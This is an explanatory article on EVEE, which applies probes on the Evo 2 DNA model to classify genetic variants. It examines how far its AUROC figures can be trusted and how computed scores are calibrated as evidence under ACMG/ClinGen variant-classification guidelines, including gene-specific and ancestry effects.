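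## Evo 2 as a classifier of patients' variants

When a laboratory sequences the DNA of a child with a suspected rare disease, it looks up the child's variants in ClinVar, a public database of genetic variants and the classifications that laboratories have submitted. A pathogenic variant causes disease and a benign one does not. Many entries are variants of uncertain significance (VUS), which give the child's doctor little to act on because the evidence isn't enough to tell whether they cause disease. Brotman Baty Institute's *New BBI Study Reveals Need for Gene-Specific Calibration* reports that VUS make up about 86% of entries for missense variants, which replace one amino acid in a protein with another.

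In April 2026, Goodfire and the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, released EVEE, the Evo Variant Effect Explorer. It uses Evo 2 to give a pathogenicity score and a written explanation for all 4.2 million variants in ClinVar, including about 2 million VUS. In the preprint *EVEE*, which is still under peer review, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants and 0.991 on short insertions and deletions. An AUROC of 0.997 means that, given one pathogenic and one benign variant, EVEE scores the pathogenic one higher about 997 times in 1,000, but what this means for a patient depends on how hard those pairs are to tell apart.

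### From a changed letter to a score

EVEE leaves Evo 2 frozen and trains a probe on its activations. It runs Evo 2 once on the reference sequence and once on the sequence with the variant, then subtracts one set of activations from the other at each position. The simplest probe would be a logistic regression, like the one in the Alzheimer's blood test, but its input must be a summary of these differences with a fixed number of entries. That summary is hard to make because a stretch of 8,000 letters, with 4,096 numbers per letter, yields about 33 million differences.

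The usual summary is the average over all T positions,

μ = (1/T) Σ xₜ

where xₜ is the list of numbers at position t. Averaging loses the information about which numbers were high at the same position. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling* illustrates the problem with proteins that bind RNA only where a certain motif lies in an unpaired loop. Take two sequences of two positions each, and write (motif, loop) for what the model detects at each position. The first sequence has (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the motif is in the loop. The second has (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it is not. Both average to (0.5, 0.5).

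Covariance pooling averages products instead:

C = (1/T) Σ xₜxₜᵀ

The entry of C for motif and loop is the average of motif × loop over the positions. It is 0.5 for the first sequence and 0 for the second, so a probe can now tell them apart. (A true covariance would subtract the mean first, but Goodfire found that this didn't help.)

C has 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million entries, far too many for a small probe. The method therefore compresses the activations with two learned matrices, L and R, before multiplying:

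M = (1/T)(XL)ᵀ(XR)

where X has one row per position. Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Frozen Plant DNA Language Model for Computational Prioritization and Functional Annotation*, adapted EVEE's probe to the genetics of melons and describe the remaining steps. They keep only the 256 positions where the reference and variant activations diverge most and compress each position to 64 numbers, so M has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. They then take a matrix square root, which stops the strongest patterns from drowning out the rest, and a final layer produces the probability.

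Goodfire's published tests of covariance pooling used a different DNA model, and the company describes them as small-scale checks. *MAPS scores held-out missense at 0.9482 AUROC*, by the Goodfire account ching-goodfire, gives a more relevant comparison. On 9,841 missense variants from 60 genes, a probe on the protein model ESMC had an AUROC of 0.933 with covariance pooling and 0.882 with averaging, and Evo 2 showed a similar gap. The data behind that comparison no longer exist, so nobody can check it.

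### What an AUROC of 0.997 can mean

#### Easy and hard types of variant

Some variants are easy to classify from the genetic code alone. A nonsense variant puts a premature stop signal in a gene and usually disables the protein. A synonymous variant leaves every amino acid unchanged and is usually harmless. Missense variants, which replace one amino acid with another, are harder to classify because a protein tolerates some replacements and not others.

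In an invented test set, 80% of the pathogenic variants are nonsense and 20% missense, while 90% of the benign variants are synonymous and 10% missense. A classifier scores every nonsense variant above every missense variant, and every missense variant above every synonymous one. It can then make mistakes only on pairs of two missense variants, which are 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of all pairs. If its AUROC on those pairs is 0.85, its overall AUROC is

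0.98 + 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.997

Even if the classifier guessed at random on missense variants, it would still reach a score of 0.99. The same applies to insertions and deletions. In a coding sequence, an insertion or deletion whose length is not a multiple of three causes a frameshift and usually disables the protein, so counting the inserted or deleted letters would separate many pathogenic cases from benign ones.

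Pearce and colleagues say that EVEE also outperforms other methods within each type of variant, which is the right comparison. But Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* gives no AUROC for missense variants alone. The released dataset, *EVEE* (2026), lists each variant's type, ClinVar classification and score, and the scores of older predictors such as AlphaMissense. Anyone could use it to calculate AUROC for each type, but the result would be too high if it included variants on which Goodfire had trained the probe.

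#### Variants of one gene on both sides of the split

A classifier can also do well by recognising which gene a variant is in. For example, genes A and B might each have 100 labelled variants, with 90 pathogenic in A and 10 in B. A classifier that gives every variant in A the same high score and every variant in B the same low score would have an AUROC of 0.90, although it can't tell two variants of the same gene apart. If developers divide variants at random between training and test sets, the classifier can learn these proportions in training and use them in the test. To prevent this, developers need to put all the variants of a gene and its related genes in the same set.

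Sun and colleagues found that their probe's performance depended heavily on how they split the data. Its AUROC was 0.748 on a set that overlapped with its training data, 0.588 on a random held-out set, and about 0.51, no better than chance, when the training and test data came from separate blocks of the genome. The drop from 0.748 shows that leakage alone can make a classifier appear useful. The 0.51 is weak evidence of how well such a probe works on human disease, because the labels were poor. They counted any variant within 20,000 letters of a trait-associated marker as positive.

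Goodfire says that EVEE generalises to held-out data, but does not explain in its announcement how it divided the variants. In *MAPS*, ching-goodfire calls EVEE's evaluation homology-aware, which suggests that related sequences were kept apart. Goodfire's software documentation, *Variant Effect Viewer*, labels the dataset "deconfounded" without saying what the company removed. A laboratory considering EVEE should ask for the exact rule used to divide the variants, because the meaning of the 0.997 result depends on it.

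#### Labels that earlier predictors helped to set

ClinVar's classifications are expert judgements, and laboratories may consider computer predictions when making them, so testing a model against these classifications can be circular. If a laboratory labels 100 borderline variants by following an older predictor that is right about 80 of them, 20 of the labels will be wrong. A new model that makes the same predictions as the old one will then score 100, while a model that is correct about every variant will score 80.

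Evo 2 was not trained on these labels, and according to Goodfire its training data contained no human genetic variation, but EVEE's probe was trained on the labels. Evo 2 may also share assumptions with the older predictors. REVEL, for example, combines several earlier scores with measures of conservation, which is how little a sequence varies across species. *AI-Assisted WES Variant Interpretation in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* cautions that REVEL's score is therefore not fully independent of other computational evidence. A model trained on genomes from many species also learns conservation, so its agreement with REVEL is not separate evidence for a classification.

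The labelled variants are probably also easier to classify than the VUS, because laboratories can label a variant only when they have enough consistent evidence. By ching-goodfire's count, about 206,000 of ClinVar's 2.5 million missense records, or 8%, had a clear classification and at least one star for review quality. More than two-thirds of those had only one of four possible stars.

Variant classifiers can also be tested against laboratory measurements instead of clinical labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of variants of one gene and measure how well each works. Pearce and colleagues report that EVEE's performance carries over to such data for BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR. This is better evidence than the ClinVar result, because a model cannot rank variants within a gene just by recognising the gene. However, all four genes are among the most studied in medicine,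 and laboratories already use some of these measurements to classify variants. A gene with few labelled variants would be a harder test.

### The protein probe with related proteins kept apart

MAPS, Goodfire's protein counterpart to EVEE, gives some idea of how a stricter test affects the score. It applies a covariance probe to the 6-billion-parameter ESMC and handles only missense variants. Its developers grouped proteins by similarity and put each group entirely in either the training set or the test set. The AUROC was 0.948 on 12,565 test variants from 581 proteins.

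MAPS ranks about 5% of pairs wrongly, compared with 0.3% for EVEE, but the two figures come from different variants, and ching-goodfire warns against comparing them directly. Part of the gap must reflect the difficulty of missense variants, and part may reflect the model or how the data were split. The older benchmark of 60 genes is more informative about the model because it tested ESMC and Evo 2 probes on the same missense variants, with no gene in both the training and test sets. AlphaMissense (0.963) and REVEL (0.949) beat every newly trained probe on that benchmark. REVEL was trained on known disease variants, which may have included some of the test variants, and the Evo 2 probe had far fewer training examples than EVEE's. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general claim that Evo 2 embeddings outperform protein models on missense variants.

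MAPS also shows the effect of testing on familiar proteins. When its developers nearly quadrupled the training data, AUROC rose from about 0.945 to as much as 0.965 on validation variants, which came from the same pool as the training variants. AUROC stayed at about 0.945 on the separate test proteins. Reporting only the validation figure would have suggested an improvement that did not extend to new protein families.

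Performance also varies widely between genes, which the pooled figure does not show. Among 161 proteins with at least 20 test variants, the median AUROC was 0.966, but 19 scored below 0.8. KCNQ2, a gene linked to epilepsy, scored 0.994, and MSH2, linked to hereditary bowel cancer, scored 0.881. A laboratory that tests for bowel cancer needs the MSH2 score. Reporting by gene is feasible. *Cross-protein transfer learning substantially improves disease variant prediction* reported results for 886 individual genes, and also reported how many benign variants a model classifies correctly when its threshold is low enough to identify nearly all the pathogenic ones.

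The uncertainty was also larger than it first appeared. Variants in the same protein tend to be similarly hard to classify, so the 12,565 variants carry less information than the same number of independent cases would. When ching-goodfire resampled whole groups of related proteins instead of single variants, the 95% confidence intervals became about twice as wide, averaging 0.017.

### One causal variant among 500

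Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when nearly everything it examines is harmless. Suppose a laboratory has narrowed a patient's variants to 500 candidates, one of which causes the disease. Its classifier has a sensitivity of 97%, meaning that it flags 97% of pathogenic variants, and a specificity of 97%, meaning that it clears 97% of benign ones. (If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.996.) The classifier will flag the causal variant with a probability of 0.97, along with an average of 499 × 0.03 ≈ 15 harmless ones. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged variants that are truly pathogenic, is

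0.97 / (0.97 + 14.97) ≈ 6%

In a test set with equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, the same classifier would have a positive predictive value of 97%. The only difference is the prevalence, the share of pathogenic variants among those classified. At its default threshold of 0.5, MAPS misses 14.6% of pathogenic variants and flags 8.7% of benign ones. Among the same 500 candidates, it would wrongly flag about 43 benign variants, and its positive predictive value would be 2%.

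Other evidence can raise the prevalence before the classifier runs. If sequencing the parents reduces the list from 500 candidates to 10, the first classifier's positive predictive value rises to 78%.

The score is also more useful for ranking the candidates than for flagging them. With an AUROC of 0.997, only 1.5 of the 499 harmless variants would outrank the causal one on average, so a geneticist could review the top of the list. That figure assumes the candidates are as easy to dismiss as ClinVar's benign variants, but they are harder because laboratories discard common and synonymous variants early. At MAPS's AUROC of 0.948, 26 harmless variants would outrank the causal one, and at the 0.85 of the invented missense example, 75 would. To count such a score as evidence in a diagnosis, a laboratory must also convert it into a probability that fits the patient's situation.

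### Other tests of Evo 2 and frozen embeddings

Researchers can also use Evo 2 without a probe. They calculate how probable the model finds each sequence and take the difference,

Δ = log P(variant sequence) − log P(reference sequence)

where a strongly negative value means that the model finds the variant surprising. Because this zero-shot score uses no ClinVar labels, it can't learn which genes have many pathogenic variants from them. *New insights into neurodevelopmental disorders by whole genome sequencing of 100 families* has already used it as additional evidence on variants found in patients, with windows of 8,000 letters and an average over both DNA strands.

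Evo 2's results vary widely. In *Evo 2 Predicts Cardiomyopathy-Associated Variants and Elucidates Their Underlying Mechanisms*, a preprint on inherited diseases of the heart muscle, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.983 on ClinVar's single-letter variants in the relevant genes. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is more sensitive to false alarms, was 0.915. The test included coding and non-coding variants from many genes, so variant types that are easy to classify and differences between genes could have raised this AUROC too. Sparse autoencoder features matched parts of heart-muscle proteins, such as actin-binding domains, and detected mutations known to disrupt them. Evo 2 also predicted how one variant affects binding by TBX5, a transcription factor active in the heart, but only after further training on labelled examples.

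Evo 2 did much worse when tested on a single gene, ACVRL1, in which variants cause malformed blood vessels. *Beyond the Black Box* reported an AUROC of 0.797 for the zero-shot score on 309 variants. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.656 to 0.921, because only 13 of the variants were benign or similar. On 39 variants that all the tools could score, Evo 2 reached 0.708, compared with 0.935 for AlphaMissense. This small test covered one gene and did not use EVEE's probe, which may well perform better. But it shows that Evo 2's general training on DNA is not enough by itself to rank variants reliably in every gene.

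*Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (Datta, Shatabda and Rahman, 2026) tested what probes can recover from five other frozen DNA models. Probes on four of the models reached 95 to 100% of the performance of fine-tuned models at recognising promoters. They averaged only 60 to 88% on splice sites, where the exact position of a few letters matters. Summarising the positions differently narrowed this gap somewhat but did not close it. A probe on DNABERT-2 scored 0.73 on pathogenic ClinVar variants, almost the same as the fine-tuned model's 0.74, so freezing was not what limited it. The study didn't test Evo 2 or covariance pooling, but its splice-site results are still a reason to examine EVEE separately on splice variants.

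### Written explanations

A score of 0.98 doesn't tell a geneticist what the variant does. To suggest a mechanism, Goodfire trained a second set of probes on reference sequences to predict known annotations, such as splice sites, regulatory elements and protein domains. EVEE runs each probe with and without the variant and records the change:

dₖ = pₖ(variant) − pₖ(reference)

where pₖ is the output of the probe for annotation k. If the splice-site probe falls from 0.95 to 0.20, its change is −0.75. Goodfire calls the full list a disruption profile. The released dataset has about 4,900 of these additional outputs per variant. A general-purpose language model then receives the profile, the pathogenicity score and information about the gene, and writes a short explanation. A published example used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

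Goodfire had another language model grade explanations of 154 well-reviewed ClinVar variants for coverage of the mechanism, biological accuracy and specificity. The explanations averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those written from the variant's metadata alone. The profile probably adds useful information, but if the metadata version also lacked the pathogenicity score, some of the improvement could come from knowing that the variant was harmful. Well-reviewed variants are also the ones a language model is most likely to have seen in training. Goodfire's announcement doesn't compare the grades with those of human geneticists.

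#### Can the annotation probes be trusted?

A probe may succeed for a trivial reason. In a test on an older protein model, ching-goodfire's probe for active sites had an AUROC of 0.945, but a classifier given only the name of the amino acid reached 0.919, because active sites favour a few amino acids. Replacing one of those amino acids could therefore change the probe's score even where there is no active site. The protein-domain probe is more trustworthy in this respect, because it scored 0.886 while the best simple baseline scored 0.606.

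High overall accuracy can also hide failure on the annotations that matter most. Sun and colleagues' annotation probe correctly labeled about 94% of positions in held-out DNA, but it found only 3% of splice donor sites, where introns begin, and no start or stop codons. Although their model is far smaller than Evo 2, the result shows why a laboratory should ask for precision and recall on each annotation.

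#### Plausible and faithful explanations

EVEE's explanations may be unfaithful even when the biology is right, because the pathogenicity probe and the annotation probes use the same activations separately, and the pathogenicity score does not depend on the disruption profile. A variant could score high because it is in a gene with many pathogenic variants, while the explanation attributes the score to a damaged splice site.

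Results from protein models suggest that this concern is realistic. On an older protein model, ching-goodfire separated pathogenic from benign variants using only the disruption profile. With all 18 annotations, the AUROC was only 0.669. A zero-shot score from a related model reached 0.873, and adding the profile raised it only to 0.879. The readable description evidently lacked most of the information that predicts disease. Benign variants can also have striking profiles. In MAPS, one benign variant moved the probes for conservation and structural confidence by about five standard deviations, which a language model could easily turn into an account of disease.

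An ablation would test faithfulness directly. If the splice-site probe is linear, its weights define a direction v of length 1 in the activations. An auditor can remove that direction at every position,

xₜ′ = xₜ − (xₜ·v)v

and run the pathogenicity probe again. If the explanation blames splicing, the score should fall much further than it does after removing a random direction that carries a similar amount of the activations' variation. Because other directions may carry the same information, the auditor should first check that a newly trained probe can no longer find splice sites.

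In a second test, the auditor would give the right gene and variant, but another variant's disruption profile, to the language model that writes the explanations. If the explanation barely changes, the model is relying on what it learned about the gene in training. If the explanation changes and the judge's score is still 3.8, the score reflects plausible detail.

Neither test can establish that the proposed mechanism operates in the patient. To check a suspected splicing fault, a laboratory can sequence RNA from the patient's cells and look for the abnormal transcript. Goodfire recommends expert review and treats the scores and explanations as hypotheses that need experimental testing. It also notes that the annotation probes can report only mechanisms biologists already know, so a variant that acts through an unknown mechanism may still get a fluent explanation based on the most similar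 known one.

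## How much a computed score may count in a genetic diagnosis

Clinical laboratories classify variants under 2015 guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology, which treat a computed score as one kind of evidence among several. A laboratory therefore can't report a variant as disease-causing just because a program such as EVEE scores it 0.98. The weight given to a score should depend on how often variants with that score turn out to be pathogenic.

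### Five classes and two codes

The guidelines sort variants into five classes: pathogenic, likely pathogenic, uncertain significance (VUS), likely benign and benign. "Likely pathogenic" means a probability of at least 90% that the variant causes disease, and "pathogenic" at least 99%. Doctors can base treatment or the testing of relatives on a variant in either of these two classes, but not on a VUS.

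To choose a class, a geneticist considers how common the variant is, whether relatives with the disease also carry it, what it does in laboratory experiments and how well the gene fits the patient's symptoms. Each kind of evidence has a code and a strength, which can be supporting (the weakest), moderate, strong or very strong. PP3 is the code for computational evidence that a variant is pathogenic, and BP4 for computational evidence that it is benign.

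The 2015 guidelines allowed either code to count only as supporting evidence, and only if all the programs a laboratory had run agreed. *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations* (Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with this rule. Many programs overlap, so their agreement adds little evidence. The guidelines also gave no cut-off scores, and laboratories differed in what they accepted as agreement.

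### Multiplying the odds

In 2018, Sean Tavtigian and colleagues showed that the ACMG rules fit a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence occurs with pathogenic variants than with benign ones. Tavtigian and colleagues assumed a 10% prior probability that a variant is pathogenic and gave very strong evidence a ratio of 350. The ratio for each weaker level is the square root of the one above. They later converted the ratios into points, so that laboratories could add points instead of multiplying ratios.

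| Strength | Points | Likelihood ratio | Probability from a 10% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 1 | 2.08 | 19% |
| Moderate | 2 | 4.33 | 32% |
| Strong | 4 | 18.7 | 68% |
| Very strong | 8 | 350 | 97% |

For example, a prior probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. One piece of moderate evidence multiplies those odds by 4.33, giving 4.33/9 = 0.48, which is a probability of 0.48/1.48, or about 32%. A probability of 90% is odds of 9 to 1, so the combined evidence has to multiply the prior odds by 81. Six points multiply them by 350^(6/8) ≈ 81, which is why "likely pathogenic" starts at six points, while "pathogenic" starts at ten. A computed score that counts as strong evidence counts for four points, so the laboratory still needs two more from another source to reach "likely pathogenic".

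In practice, the classes may be more reliable than these thresholds require. Yuya Kobayashi of the testing company Invitae says in The Scientist's *Genetic Variant Classification* that new data confirmed the company's "likely" classifications 99.9% of the time. He infers that many variants now labelled uncertain already exceed the 90% threshold. These findings come from Invitae's review of its own classifications, which covered more than 2 million variants over eight years.

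### A points system still in draft

ACMG and three partner organisations are rewriting the guidelines around a points system. *Adapt to ACMG Sequence Variant Classification (SVC) 4.0*, a planning note for the variant-interpretation program ELLA, gives 2024 as the expected date, but the new version was still a draft in late July 2026. One of the partners, the Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), runs an online calculator for piloting the draft and warns users that it is not for clinical use. ClinGen's *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) records a change on 23 July to how the calculator awards points for one group of codes.

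In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues (2026) asked more than 40 curators from 25 institutions to classify 20 variants under the draft standards. The curators all agreed on 14 variants when using three broad classes (pathogenic or likely pathogenic, uncertain, and benign or likely benign). The draft also divides the uncertain class into high, middle and low, and on that finer scale they all agreed on only eight. Because the organisers supplied the evidence, these differences came from judgement alone, and laboratories that search for their own evidence would probably differ more. A further pilot will cover 30 variants and include more than 100 people.

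Some laboratories already use points with the 2015 codes, but their cut-offs differ. Laner (2026) started the benign class at −4 points in a talk, while the Mayo Clinic (2026) starts it at −6 in teaching slides. A variant with −5 points is therefore benign under the first scheme but likely benign under the second.

### From a score to a strength of evidence

Pejaver and colleagues, working with ClinGen, replaced the 2015 rule on agreement between programs with a measured calibration of 13 predictors. They collected 11,834 rare missense variants, from 1,914 genes, that had clear classifications in ClinVar in December 2019. They removed any variants that developers had published as training data for the predictors.

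They also needed a prior probability, which ClinVar can't supply because its share of pathogenic variants doesn't match the population's. Using gnomAD, a database of variants in the general population, they estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. A lower prior means that stronger evidence is needed to reach the same final probability, so the required ratios rose to 2.41 for supporting evidence, 5.79 for moderate and 33.5 for strong.

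For each score s, they then estimated a local likelihood ratio,

lr(s) = p(s | pathogenic) / p(s | benign)

and from it the local posterior probability, which is the chance that a variant with that score is pathogenic:

P(pathogenic | s) = lr(s) × q / [(lr(s) − 1) × q + 1]

where q is the prior, 0.0441. Few variants have exactly the same score, so the researchers used a window around each one, wide enough to hold at least 100 labelled variants and 3% of the gnomAD variants.

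Suppose a labelled set has equal numbers of pathogenic and benign variants, and one window of scores contains 80 pathogenic and 20 benign variants, a ratio of 4. A rare variant from the general population with a score in that window has a posterior probability of only 16% of being pathogenic, even though four-fifths of the labelled variants there are. The score counts as supporting evidence.

A cut-off is the lowest score above which every window meets the required ratio. To allow for chance, Pejaver and colleagues repeated the estimate on 10,000 bootstrap samples and used the conservative end of the confidence interval. They rejected the simpler method of averaging over all variants above a cut-off because variants with very high scores would make borderline ones look more convincing than they are.

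BayesDel, MutPred2, REVEL and VEST4 reached strong evidence for pathogenicity and at least moderate evidence for benignity. At their developers' cut-offs, three of the most widely used tools, SIFT, PolyPhen-2 and CADD, did not reach even supporting evidence for pathogenicity, and they flagged between 29% and 65% of the gnomAD variants as damaging. CADD's usual cut-off of 20 fell in the range that counts as moderate evidence that a variant is benign.

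#### AlphaMissense, ESM1b and VARITY

In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) applied the same method and data to three newer tools: AlphaMissense, from Google DeepMind; ESM1b, a protein language model; and VARITY_R, a predictor trained on rare variants. The table shows the score at which each strength of evidence for pathogenicity begins. Lower scores suggest pathogenicity for ESM1b, and higher scores do for the other two.

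| Tool | Supporting | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEL | 0.644 | 0.773 | 0.932 |
| AlphaMissense | 0.792 | 0.906 | 0.990 |
| ESM1b | −10.7 | −12.2 | −24.0 |
| VARITY_R | 0.675 | 0.842 | 0.965 |

AlphaMissense's developers call a variant "likely pathogenic" if it scores above 0.564. In the calibration, scores from 0.170 to 0.791 count as no evidence in either direction, so a variant with that label may earn no points. Bergquist and colleagues object to the label because in a clinic it means that someone has combined several kinds of evidence. ESM1b's developers suggested a cut-off of −7.5, which is also too weak to count as evidence. No variant in a second test set scored as low as −24.0, ESM1b's threshold for strong evidence, so that level has little practical use.

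The newer tools were at best modestly better than the four already recommended. The researchers also tested EVE, a model trained on related protein sequences, but it had no scores for about half of the benign variants, and they did not recommend it.

Predictors can define "strong" evidence differently. The 2025 paper *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* uses a 10% prior and a top ratio of 350, so its threshold for strong evidence is a ratio of 18.7 instead of 33.5. A laboratory can't compare how many variants two tools place in the strong category unless both calibrations used the same prior.

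#### How many variants reach each strength

For each tool that reached strong evidence for pathogenicity in the 2022 calibration, 1.4% to 1.7% of gnomAD variants scored that high. Most of the 13 tools gave no usable evidence, or no score at all, for 26% to 50% of variants. Some geneticists worried that the new rules would produce too many strong results. Stenton and colleagues checked this in *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations*, using the genomes of 300 people with rare diseases. They found a median of one strong result per person, with a range of 0 to 4.

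People in the general population have about as many of these variants. Hoffing, Zeiberg and colleagues (2026), in *Ancestry-specific performance of variant effect predictors in clinical variant classification*, found an average of 1.6 to 1.8 per person in UK Biobank. A geneticist should therefore expect to find a strong result in a patient whether or not it explains the illness. Many of these variants may lie in genes that cause disease only when both copies are faulty, or in genes unrelated to the symptoms.

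Pejaver and colleagues recommend that a laboratory choose one tool before seeing any scores. *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification* reports that AlphaMissense classified as benign 337 of 2,180 VUS to which existing tools had given PP3. For those 337 variants, a laboratory that chose its tool after seeing the scores could obtain evidence for or against pathogenicity, whichever it preferred.

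#### DNA foundation models

ClinGen has so far recommended seven tools, all calibrated for missense variants, and none is a DNA foundation model such as Evo 2 or AlphaGenome. Pejaver and colleagues designed their method to work for any tool and any type of variant, so a laboratory could apply it to EVEE. The laboratory would need labelled variants that Goodfire had not used to train EVEE's probe, such as those classified after that training.

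Non-coding variants would also need their own prior. If 1 in 1,000 rare non-coding variants near disease genes were pathogenic, reaching a 90% probability of pathogenicity would require a combined likelihood ratio of 9 × 999 = 8,991, compared with 81 for a 10% prior. A score that counts as strong evidence for a missense variant would barely change the conclusion for one of these non-coding variants.

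### What one cut-off for every gene hides

The ClinGen cut-offs are averages over about 1,900 genes. In the preprint *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors*, Chen, Fayer and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate prior for each of 648 genes, ranging from almost 0 to 32.2% with a median of 5%. A likelihood ratio of 5.79, the minimum for moderate evidence, gives a 73% probability that a variant is pathogenic in the gene with the highest prior, but only 6% in a gene with a prior of 1%.

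Scores also behave differently from gene to gene. In the bowel cancer gene MSH2, some REVEL scores that count as evidence for pathogenicity were no more common among pathogenic variants than among benign ones. The genome-wide cut-offs gave evidence in the correct direction for 53% of the gene's labelled variants, compared with 93% for cut-offs fitted to MSH2 alone. The 93% may be too high if the researchers measured it on the variants they had used for fitting. *ACMG/AMP interpretation of BRCA1 missense variants* found that AlphaMissense scores up to 0.65 were good evidence that a variant in BRCA1, a breast cancer gene, is benign, but the genome-wide calibration treats scores between 0.169 and 0.792 as no evidence either way.

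Chen and colleagues also ran a test that avoids much of the circularity in ClinVar's labels. ClinGen's expert panels record every piece of evidence behind their classifications, so the researchers could replace the panels' computational evidence for 787 variants with their own. The number of VUS fell from 135 to 103, and no variant moved from pathogenic to benign or the reverse. In 16 genes, they also compared REVEL's evidence with classifications that did not depend on computational evidence. REVEL's evidence agreed with 83 to 100% of these classifications, depending on the gene.

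Only 132 genes, about 3% of those linked to disease, had enough labelled variants. Little can be learned from the rest, as a small example in *Evolutionary Curriculum Learning Improves Biological Sequence Modeling* (Zhu and Nishi, 2026) shows. The test set for the cancer gene PTEN had 111 pathogenic variants and 2 benign ones, so the model's AUROC of 1.000 means only that the two benign variants ranked below all the others. For the heart gene SCN5A, the test set had no benign variants.

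For genes with few labels, Chen and colleagues pooled parts of different proteins whose scores were distributed similarly. This covered 2,637 genes, but the gain was less certain. When tested against classifications made without computational evidence, the pooled cut-offs beat the genome-wide ones in 7 of 14 genes. With REVEL, they also lowered by 11 percentage points the share of known pathogenic variants that received evidence for pathogenicity.

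#### Gain-of-function variants

Most predictors score how unusual an amino acid change is compared with those that have persisted through evolution. This works best for variants that impair a protein's function. Some variants instead cause disease by making a protein too active, and they can leave its structure almost intact.

Suppose a gene has 100 pathogenic variants. Fifty destroy the protein and have REVEL scores above 0.932, and fifty make it overactive and score below 0.290. Under the genome-wide calibration, the first fifty scores are strong evidence for pathogenicity, but the other fifty are evidence that the variants are benign, so a laboratory would subtract points from a correct diagnosis. Chen and colleagues name disease mechanism as one reason predictors vary between genes, but their calibration by gene does not separate the two kinds of variant within a gene.

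The score also does not show whether a variant increases or reduces the protein's activity. In SCN5A, a variant can score high whether it increases or reduces the flow of sodium into heart cells, but the two effects cause different rhythm disorders, which can need different drugs.

#### Counting the same evidence twice

Adding points assumes that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. Under the code PM1, a variant's location in a critical part of a protein counts as moderate evidence that the variant causes disease. Such regions have usually changed little in evolution, which is a main reason predictors give high scores there.

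A variant with PM1 and a strong computed score earns 2 + 4 = 6 points and is classed as likely pathogenic, with a 90% probability of being pathogenic. But if PM1 adds no information beyond the score, the true likelihood ratio is still 18.7 and the probability is 68%. Pejaver and colleagues therefore cap the two codes at four points combined. The cap is a judgement, and they say further analysis is needed to determine how much the codes overlap.

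Population frequency raises the same problem. Laboratories already count rarity as evidence, so Bergquist and colleagues did not calibrate tools that rely on it.

### Ancestry: errors in the model and errors in the labels

A model may appear less accurate for one ancestry group because the model is biased, because the labels are, or both. Suppose a harmless variant is fairly common in West Africa but absent from a database of mostly European genomes. A laboratory may take its absence as evidence that it causes disease and label it likely pathogenic. A model that correctly gives the variant a low score will then appear wrong. If developers train a model on such labels, it may learn to give harmless African variants high scores, which would harm patients.

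Hoffing and colleagues examined 425,978 people in UK Biobank. In genes enriched for links to disease, people of African ancestry had an average of 161 rare missense variants, compared with 94 for people of European ancestry. Yet the number of variants with strong computational evidence for pathogenicity was almost the same in all six ancestry groups. Because the comparison does not use clinical labels for the variants, it is fairly direct evidence against a large bias in the models' highest scores.

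The researchers then measured accuracy on labelled variants. When they pooled all variants, accuracy differed significantly in nearly all of 15 comparisons between European and other groups. When they compared only variants of similar frequency, it differed significantly in 5 of 42 comparisons. The databases contain far more Europeans and so include more of their very rare variants, which predictors classify most accurately. This difference in frequency made accuracy appear to depend on ancestry in the pooled comparison.

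This result is reassuring, but the labels came from ClinVar and a similar database, so a bias shared by the labels and the models could go unnoticed. Frequency estimates are also poor for groups with few people in gnomAD.

Other work has found ancestry bias in some models. The review *From conservation scores to language models* cites a benchmark of 14 ancestry groups in which predictors trained on clinical labels called too many variants pathogenic in non-European groups. Predictors that used no population data did not have this problem. Such comparisons are hard to interpret unless they also account for variant frequency.

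*Evaluating variant pathogenicity prediction tools to establish African inclusive guidelines* tested 54 tools and shows how much the choice of labels can matter. On ClinVar's labels, the tools detected 77% of African pathogenic variants and 74% of European ones. On labels that a program generated by applying the ACMG rules, they detected 66% of African pathogenic variants and 71% of European ones. The tools were the same, so the reversal must come from the labels or from the different variants in each set.

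A fairer test would use outcomes that don't depend on earlier clinical judgements. Dawood, Coyote-Maestas and Gallego Romero (2024) recommend laboratory measurements of thousands of variants per gene, because a cell assay gives the same result whoever carries the variant. *Benchmarking computational variant effect predictors by their ability to infer human traits* instead compared scores with people's measured traits. AlphaMissense ranked first in both UK Biobank, which is more than 90% European, and the US cohort All of Us, where more than half of participants identify as racial or ethnic minorities. A tool that ranks first in both cohorts can still be less accurate for some groups than for others.

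Even an unbiased predictor leaves people of some ancestries with more indeterminate scores than others. Hoffing and colleagues found an average of 34.9 variants with indeterminate scores per person of African ancestry, compared with 22.3 for Admixed American ancestry, the lowest average of the six groups.

### A standard that never looks inside the model

ClinGen's calibration needs only a list of scores and a list of labels. The method is the same for a simple measure of conservation and a large neural network, and nobody has to explain how either produces its scores.

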